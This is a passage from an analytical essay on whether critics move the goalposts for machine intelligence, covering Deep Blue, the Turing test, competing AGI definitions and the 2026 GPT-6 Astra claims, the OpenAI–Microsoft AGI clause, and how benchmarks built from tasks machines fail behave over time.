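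Both sides made testable claims. If the models solve the shuffled puzzles once they have help with counting, then counting was the problem. Testing matters because defenders of machines can make excuses too. They can blame any failure on bad instructions or too little time, and unless the explanation can be tested, this is no better than dismissing every success as a trick.

Critics are also unfair when they demand performance that people don't reach. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the tendency to compare nonhumans with an exaggerated picture of human ability. A linguist might count every grammatical mistake by a language model as evidence that it hasn't learned grammar, but blame people's mistakes on tiredness. Treating the mistakes differently requires evidence that they have different causes.

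### Chimpanzees with tools

People have had this argument about animals. Anthropologists used to describe man as the toolmaker. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees, in what is now Tanzania, strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Louis Leakey, the anthropologist who had sent her there, replied that people would have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human.

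Redefining man was reasonable, because a definition of humans that also fits chimpanzees is a bad one. People could change the definition and still count toolmaking as a sign of intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) still cites the tools of chimpanzees and the hooked tools of New Caledonian crows as evidence of animal technology and innovation. It concludes that, apart from complex language, human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that of many animals.

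Toolmaking held up better than chess as a sign of intelligence because chimpanzees weren't designed to make tools, while Deep Blue was built to play chess. Chimpanzees also recognize symbols and solve unfamiliar problems, so their use of twigs to catch termites fits with other evidence of broad ability. Deep Blue had no other abilities to suggest that its chess came from general intelligence.

Researchers discount some animal abilities as well. Pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, but Pothos and Widdows wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because nearly all pigeons have evolved the ability. They say the same about a person who learns to walk. Discounting an ability this way is fair because they give a reason and apply it to their own species.

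Pothos and Widdows are less convincing when they propose a new distinction between people and animals. They say that animals seem to invent things only by gradual trial and error, whereas people often have a sudden realization, as with the discovery of penicillin. But people also invent a great deal by trial and error. They also report that chimpanzees sometimes finish shaping a tool before using it, which suggests that the chimpanzees have the result in mind.

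### Lowering the standard

Researchers sometimes lower the standard instead. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, calls moving the goalposts "enabling and positive" for AI, but he means that the field had loosened its measures of success.

His example is translation. Early researchers compared machines with human translators and measured how far the machines fell short of perfection. They would translate a sentence from English into Russian and back to see what survived. By 2017 most people used machine translation to get the gist of a web page, and were happy with anything better than nothing. In Darwiche's terms, researchers had stopped measuring the distance from 100% and started measuring the distance from 0%. This change let them build useful products without solving the original problem, and learn that machines could do some of these tasks tolerably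 well without an explicit model of the world.

Machine translation has improved much since then, so his verdict on it is out of date. But his account explains why some critics get blamed for raising a standard they never changed. If researchers loosen a test and a machine passes the easier version, anyone who still asks for the original will seem to be making a new demand. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, for instance, the judges had no human to compare the machine with. Anyone who dismissed the experiment for that reason was asking for the test Turing had described in 1950.

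### Judging the process

Now that machines match people's results on so many tasks, some researchers want to judge how machines produce those results. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology experiments, to 97 people and to AI agents based on three 2025 models. On 13 tasks, the agents scored about as well as the people. The researchers then trained a program to tell the two apart, and measured the chance that it would rate a random person as more human than a random agent. On those 13 tasks, the chance was 55%, barely better than guessing, when the program used only the scores, and 88% when it used details such as the order of clicks and what each participant did after a mistake.

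This is good evidence that the agents worked differently, but not that they were less intelligent. An agent that looks at a screenshot and clicks the right squares in an unusual order has still found them, and concluding that it can't see would be mechanistic chauvinism. Rmus and colleagues mainly want to tell people from machines online, and for that purpose any difference is enough. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, so they have an interest in the answer.

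Machines can also learn to imitate a process. Rmus and colleagues trained models directly on their measures of how people behave, and the average gap between models and people fell to 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for ordinary AI agents. On tasks the training hadn't covered, the gap was 0.66.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence *is* the process of trying, failing and revising. They list seven features of this process, including coping with uncertainty, deciding what the problem is, and changing as a result of the work. They don't require a machine to use the same steps as a human brain, and even a swarm of bees choosing a nest site has some of the features. They assessed nine kinds of AI system and found that none decided for itself what problem to solve.

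Richardson and colleagues propose giving the solver a question that is phrased as if it had a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one. The solver gets credit for noticing. In another proposed test, the solver gets a problem and later a similar one, with its records of the first removed, to see whether it learned anything. These are good tests because people can take them too, but the proposal is theoretical and the researchers report no results. Many people might confidently answer the unanswerable question. Someone who could no longer form new memories would probably do badly on the second test but might still be brilliant to talk to, so it is doubtful that intelligence requires all seven features.

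### Four questions to ask

When somebody raises the standard after a machine's success, four questions help to distinguish a correction from an excuse:

1. Did anyone state the objection beforehand?
2. Is there a reason for it that would still be good if the machine had failed?
3. Do the critics apply it equally to people?
4. Does it predict a further failure that someone can check?

An objection raised before a machine succeeds can't have been invented to explain that success away, though it may still be wrong. Raising the standard afterward may be reasonable if critics learned something new from how the machine did the task, as they did with Deep Blue. Holding machines to a standard that people don't meet is much harder to justify. Of these four considerations, a predicted failure is the most useful, because the machine might succeed, and the critic would then have to concede something.

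One example is the objection that Deep Blue's victory didn't show general intelligence. Hofstadter hadn't said so beforehand, since in 1979 he had expected the opposite. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to saying it in 1988. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like adults, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

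The objection that Deep Blue could only play chess holds whether it won or lost. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats it as a prime example of narrow AI. We would apply the same standard to a person, because an adult who played superb chess but couldn't learn any other game or follow a recipe wouldn't seem generally intelligent. The objection also implies that Deep Blue would fail at anything other than chess, which was easy to check and true. So people were right to stop treating chess as proof of general intelligence in a machine, even though most noticed the problem late.

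The complaint that Deep Blue "only calculates" is a weaker reason for thinking that chess has little to do with intelligence. Grandmasters calculate too, and people admire them for it, so the complaint depends on judging humans and machines by different standards.

One objection to the Turing test is that the judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA made this a reasonable worry in 1966, long before GPT-4.5 passed. Rapaport separates credulous judges, who chat, from incredulous ones, who probe. Expert judges would be a higher standard than Turing's, since he asked for an average interrogator and said in 1952 that the jury shouldn't be experts on machines. But the risk of fooling ordinary judges is a good reason to ask for more than he did, and the higher standard would apply equally to people, because the human in each game would face the same expert. If the objection is right, specialists with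 an hour to ask questions would pick out the machine far more often than students did in five minutes.

The other objection is that passing for human isn't thinking. Searle and Block had both said this by 1981, for reasons unrelated to any machine's success. Critics differ on whether they apply the objection to people as well as machines. The 2006 essay in The New Atlantis held that we accept any human as a thinking being on sight, which exempts people from the test. Block's version need not exempt them, since we also think less of a person who is only reciting. Turing noted that examiners question students aloud to find out whether they really understand something or have learned it "parrot fashion".

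But this objection gives no reason to expect the machine to fail at anything. Block designed his imaginary machine to say everything an intelligent person would say, so no conversation could expose it. A critic who suspects that a real chatbot has memorized its answers can predict that it will do badly on unfamiliar subjects, and can turn out to be wrong. Any critic could go on saying that the chatbot isn't really thinking, even if it ran a company, proved theorems and wrote good novels. That might be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a machine will do any of those things.

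## Why do experts disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He gave them no criteria for deciding. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another report of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

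OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the smartest and best-aligned in the world, but NDTV noted that the company's official documents didn't formally declare AGI. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI did claim that Astra meaningfully approximates AGI.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus also argued that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions of AGI. But there are several such definitions, and the same model can count as AGI under one and not under another.

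### What would count as AGI?

Breadth is the easiest standard to meet. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Like a chess program, a language model learns one task, but its task is to predict the next word of a text, which it can't do well without learning a lot about the world. For example, finishing the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had" requires knowing that ice cream melts in the sun, as well as knowing grammar.

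Agüera y Arcas concludes that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. A person who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but Agüera y Arcas argues that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. He also treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

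OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs constant supervision wouldn't qualify, nor would one that only matches people. Read literally, the definition also covers physical work such as nursing and bricklaying, which no chatbot can do without a body.

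Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose replacing a single threshold for AGI with levels based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Deep Blue would rate very high on performance and very low on range. With levels, two people can agree that a chatbot is general but mediocre without having to settle whether it counts as AGI.

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing machines with a profile of human cognitive abilities, so that a brilliant result in one ability can't hide a gap in another. A machine might solve olympiad problems and still fall short because it couldn't remember what you told it yesterday. But somebody has to decide which abilities belong in the profile, and a capable mind organized very differently from ours might do badly on it.

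Finally, some definitions of general intelligence focus on learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. François Chollet, who founded the benchmarks, defined intelligence similarly in 2019.

The choice between these standards is partly a value judgment. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. Defining AGI by economically valuable work, for example, means counting a nanny's work but not a parent's care for their own children.

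### Five verdicts on Astra

| Standard | What would count as success | How Astra does |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | An open-ended range of tasks, including ones it wasn't directly trained for | Passes, but so did the models of 2023 |
| Paid work | Outperforming people at most valuable work, largely unaided | Not shown |
| Levels | No single pass mark | Gets a level, and people can argue about which |
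| Profile | Human-level results on each of a list of abilities | Depends on its weakest abilities and on where you set the pass mark |
| Learning | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a person | Promising on unfamiliar games, unproven elsewhere |

Paid work is the hardest of these to judge. In *AI is now superior to humans*, Goldstuck compares the charter's definition with the scores OpenAI published. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks in real software. On AutomationBench, which tests whether AI agents can complete business workflows across several applications, it scored 41.4%, more than double its predecessor's 18.1%.

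The 41.4% score on AutomationBench doesn't show that Astra falls short of the charter's definition, because the definition compares machines with people, and people might also do badly on the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, but this ranking only compares models with each other. Anyone who claims that Astra meets the definition has to show that it outperforms people at most work, and neither result is evidence of that.

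The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests learning with unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out for themselves. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with context-management features OpenAI had designed for it, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are also deterministic and have definite goals, whereas real life is much messier.

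ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so the standard doesn't seem to have risen in response to the machine's score. Lukas Donkers, who helped build the games, made the same point before Astra in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, adding that you could be very confident AGI hadn't arrived as long as the benchmark was unsolved. The benchmark works like the written part of a driving test, which can show that someone isn't ready to drive but can't show that they are.

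The choice of definition matters more because AI has improved unevenly. AI is jagged, meaning that it is excellent at some things and poor at others, often in ways that surprise people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes the name "strange intelligence" for this combination. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that it once seemed possible for AI to progress from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, in which case machines would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because progress has been jagged instead, she expects that machines could meet some definitions long before others. By her count, serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

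### The argument in *Nature*

The February claim came from a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists, who answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They didn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either.

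Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they used:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They argued that the best language models had already reached the first two, and that hardly any humans reach the third. Their main argument was about fairness. Like Rapaport, they pointed out that nobody looks inside other people's heads before crediting them with intelligence, and they added that we judge people intelligent on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

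They also answered critics who say general intelligence requires goals of one's own, a body, or quick learning. The Oracle at Delphi spoke only when asked a question, Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew sharp replies in its comments. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics point out that humans can also control a body. They could answer that catching a ball isn't a *cognitive* task, but then they would need to explain what "cognitive" means.

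The philosopher Edward Feser first objects, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), that the definition would be circular because "cognitive" commonly means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, and that it lists things intelligent beings do, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. In his view, intelligence has to do with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

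Feser then argues that we already know AI isn't intelligent. He compares it to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks get, we know they aren't doing real magic because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion. He says computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so better programs can only produce more convincing simulations of intelligence.

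The comparison with magicians works because everybody agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people don't agree about what produces human understanding. As Krašovec pointed out about Lee Sedol's brain, you can describe neurons just as mechanically. Feser, whose book on human nature is called *Immortal Souls*, would presumably deny that neurons do all the thinking. But then his argument depends on a controversial view of the human mind, and anyone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept his conclusion about Astra.

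A reader asked Feser whether there is anything computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Feser replied that programs can often "be tripped up" because they don't grasp meaning, but that fixing such mistakes would only improve the simulation. So his objection, like Searle's, doesn't predict any lasting failure.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, gave a better answer to the argument about fairness. A quick look is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you learn that people have been working hard to make convincing fakes and that some may be in this store. Likewise, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human is relevant evidence, and using it isn't bias.

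That is right, and it is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people. But Maudlin doesn't think any test of performance could be enough because, as Ned Block argued, a machine could just look up its answers. He responds to the objection that the table of answers would be larger than the visible universe by saying that language models have shown that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

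Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims like this one confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. His objection is the easiest of these to test. If he is right, a model that does well on exams should do noticeably worse on an unfamiliar job with unclear instructions.

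Some critics object to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* comment for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. The difference matters because many readers take "AGI" to mean a machine that could do nearly everybody's job, and passing exams in many subjects doesn't prove that a machine can do this. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, ask whether even humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence because they considered it too remote from most discussion of AI.

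### Experts move the standard both ways

Researchers began using the term AGI partly to raise the standard. By then, the field had built many programs that did one thing well, and some researchers wanted to return to its original goal. Melanie Mitchell gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative". She thinks it implied that everyone else was wasting their time on limited problems, though some of those problems, such as playing games, later helped machine intelligence advance.

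Since then some people have raised the standard for AGI further. Agüera y Arcas complains that many now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before companies took up the term, says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn and reason much better. No human could meet that standard. His more modest complaint, that a machine shouldn't need to train on the whole internet, is fairer, because people learn without reading that much.

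Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is an odd objection to a claim of *human-level* intelligence. He would have a stronger objection if he listed things he can do that Astra can't. The creative spark may be one, but he would need to say what a machine would have to produce to show that it had one.

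Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop a published definition of AGI, but after Astra he turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on whether he made the bet before anyone had seen Astra. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus also called Astra pretty impressive, cited reports that it was a genuine advance, and felt vindicated because it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade.

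Other people have lowered the standard. Some time before Astra, Huang said that AGI had already arrived, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" (Briggs, *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*), a standard that crows also meet.

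Brockman may not have moved the standard. Earlier in 2026 he had said he was "70 to 80% there", and he expected AGI within a couple of years that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Astra may have been much better than he had expected, or he may have become less demanding. Because he called AGI fuzzy and left the verdict to users, we can't tell which.

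Musser writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between machines and people with each advance to keep them apart, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. These companies have an obvious motive, because AGI sounds like a much better product than a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, also benefits. But commercial interests can also raise the standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which matter for profits but aren't expected of an intelligent person. Marcus has an incentive to deny that AGI has arrived, because he has spent years arguing that this kind of AI is overrated and has also made a bet.

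### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, the definition of AGI affected Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison explains that Microsoft would lose its rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible.

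The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was easier to check, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a chatbot could pass by being profitable enough.

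In October 2025 the companies revised the agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
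- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would run through 2032 and include models developed after it.

The new arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead.

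Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months later. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had to defend a formal declaration before a panel of experts, with a great deal of money depending on the result. By September 2026, he could make the claim without convincing anybody. This doesn't mean he was insincere, but the announcement is weaker evidence than the same words would have been a year earlier.

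### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it hardly matters who is right, because AGI isn't a milestone. They made this argument in 2025, after several commentators had described o3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody at the first nuclear test had to debate whether the bomb worked, and its use soon changed the war. With AGI, they argue, no particular level of ability makes an unmistakable difference, and reaching one has no immediate effect on the world.

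Narayanan and Kapoor reason that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments have to change laws. Electricity took decades to spread, and even during the Industrial Revolution growth averaged less than 3% a year. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by what a system can do, and the same system can have very different effects depending on how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody else a reason to act.

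The Microsoft agreement was an exception. Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if AGI had been announced, but only because the two companies had written the term into a contract, and they later took it out. OpenAI didn't need to know whether Astra was AGI to decide how to release it. The company restricted the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities because it judged that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

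The argument from slow adoption is less certain. An AI system might help redesign a factory and train its workers, which electricity couldn't do. If it can, the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. AGI could then have large effects quite soon, even if nobody could say exactly when it arrived.

*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* explains the timing of the dispute by imagining friends who want to spend a holiday in New York. While they are far away, they agree on the direction. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which theatre. The post concludes that people argue about whether AGI is here because we are so close to it that the term has lost its meaning. Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, made a similar comparison in June 2026, saying that a vague destination causes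 disputes only as you get near it.

The two arguments are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why no single event has ended the dispute, and the New York comparison explains why the definitions rarely conflicted before. In 2015 no system was general by Agüera y Arcas's standard or the charter's, so either definition led to the same answer, but by 2026 the answer depended on which definition people used.

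Disagreement is weak evidence that AGI is near, though. Experts could also disagree if the field were not getting closer to AGI, and Marcus thinks the industry may be taking the wrong approach altogether. People already disagreed about whether machines could think when the best machines played checkers. Much more money is also at stake now, which would produce more claims and rebuttals even if the machines had hardly changed.

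The comparison also may understate the remaining distance. Friends who reach Times Square and find that they meant Brooklyn can take the subway, but if Toner is right that AI is jagged, a system could satisfy the breadth definition years before it satisfies the charter's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models had reached AGI in 2023, and three years later Astra's published results still don't show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

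## What can a benchmark made of tasks that machines still fail tell us?

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 because AI models had become too good at ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Researchers replace a saturated benchmark with tasks that the best systems still get wrong, so the first scores on the new benchmark are very low. Sceptics quote those scores to show how far AI has to go, and a year later enthusiasts quote the latest scores to show how fast it is improving.

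### Choosing tasks that machines fail

The most direct way to build such a benchmark is to try every candidate question on current models and throw away the ones they answer correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam this way and released it in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions, written by specialists in many academic subjects. Every model they tested at launch scored below 10%. Low scores were expected, because they had removed most of the questions such models could answer.

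The number of questions that failed to stump the models is more informative than the launch score. Specialists made over 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded, so roughly four in five failed. If 99 in 100 had failed, the launch score could have been just as low, but the specialists would have had to work much harder to produce the benchmark.

A benchmark made of questions that a model got wrong will also include some that it missed by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. You ask each question once and keep the 500 or so that it gets wrong, so its score on your benchmark is zero. If you ask those 500 again, it will get about 250 right without having learned anything. Designers can reduce this effect by asking each question several times or using several models, but some of the early improvement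 on such a benchmark may still be due to chance.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is also set at expert level. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians. Almost everyone would fail these problems, so a model's failure on one doesn't show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are different because ordinary people have to be able to do the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks and that between them they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public had to solve each task. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people try each game, and at least two must finish every level the first time they see it.

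"Humans can solve 100%" means that somebody solved each task, and a typical person may do much worse. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Many of the ARC-AGI-3 games were finished by at least six of the ten testers, but a game that eight out of ten people fail to finish isn't easy in the usual sense.

ARC Prize also required that random button presses win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. These rules for admitting a game concern people and random play. ARC Prize selects for machine failure mainly when it designs a new version, by choosing a kind of task that current AI does badly. The paper calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence "definitionally a moving target". That sounds like Tesler's theorem used as a research method, but each version has a date and a scoring rule, so anyone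 can check later whether machines have caught up.

### Coloured grids and games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-1 task contains a few pairs of coloured grids (Pfister and Jud, 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*). An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. You have to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

An ARC-AGI task might use mirroring as its rule. The first pair of grids could show a red L on the left of one grid and a backwards red L on the right of the other. The next pair could show a blue staircase climbing to the right, then one climbing to the left. You then get a grid with a green hook and have to draw its mirror image in the right place. One wrong cell counts as failure. People need about 30 seconds on average for a task in ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2.

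ARC-AGI-3's games also use coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the controls or the goal.

For each level a machine finishes, the scorers divide a good human player's number of actions by the machine's, then square the result to get the score. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. So an overall score of 25% could mean that a machine won a quarter of the games in as few actions as the person, or that it won all of them using twice as many.

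### The same launch score at two speeds

A simple model shows what a low launch score can tell you. Suppose that the chance of solving a task depends only on the system's ability, *a*, and the task's difficulty, *d*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Suppose designers choose tasks 3 units harder than the best system's ability, so that d = a + 3. That system's chance of success on each task is 1/(1 + e³), so it scores about 5% at launch. To score 95%, a system needs an ability 3 units above the tasks' difficulty, which is 6 units more than the best system had at launch.

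| Time since launch | Score if ability rises 2 units a year | Score if ability rises 6 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 5% | 5% |
| Six months | 12% | 50% |
| One year | 27% | 95% |
| Three years | 95% | Almost 100% |

The launch score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure the speed of progress. A critic who made a new benchmark this way every year could truthfully report a score of 5% each time, however fast AI was improving.

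The benchmark does last longer when progress is slow, three years compared with one in the fast case. But you can compare the lifetimes of two benchmarks only if their designers were equally strict. If the tasks were just 1 unit above the best system's ability, ability would have to rise by only 4 units for the score to reach 95%, and that would take two years even at the slow speed. If designers became less strict over time, benchmarks would be beaten sooner and AI would seem to be speeding up.

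In this example the launch score would reveal what the designers had done, because it would be 27% instead of 5%. Scores near zero are less helpful. A system will most likely score exactly zero on a test of 100 tasks whether they are 6 or 12 units too hard for it. To reach 95%, its ability has to rise by 9 units in the first case and 15 in the second, but a launch score of zero doesn't show which rise is needed.

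The model also explains why benchmark scores can leap. Ability rises at a constant rate in both columns, but the score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when its predecessor, released three months earlier, had scored 0.43%, and he called this 20 times better. Astra's later 62.7% was only 8 times better than 7.8%. In the model, though, each step is a rise in ability of about 3 units. This is only a rough guide, because ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't really chances of success, but it shows why the ratio of two scores is a bad measure of progress.

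### How long five benchmarks lasted

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 2020: 0% | o3 preview, December 2024: 87.5%; Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 97.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Best models at launch: about 9% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 37.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, April 2025: 3% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 90.4% |
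| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best model at launch: about 5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 97.6%, on a corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. Then, within the same year, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%. In the model, that last rise is almost 5 units. You can't tell whether it was faster than the earlier progress, because GPT-3's score of 0% could put it almost any number of units below 5%.

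ARC Prize did see a break, because o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, while earlier models answered more or less at once. ARC Prize wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced such results. Forecasts that assume AI will only get bigger can miss this kind of change. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, counted the wrong answers that AI systems gave before a right one, and found that larger models needed fewer attempts. They extended the trend and estimated that a model able to find answers reliably across general language tasks would need 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Building the hardware for it would take 70 years at the historical rate of improvement in chips. Their standard is stricter than an ARC score, so o3 doesn't refute them. But the 70-year estimate depends on techniques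 staying the same, and o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 came from a change in technique.

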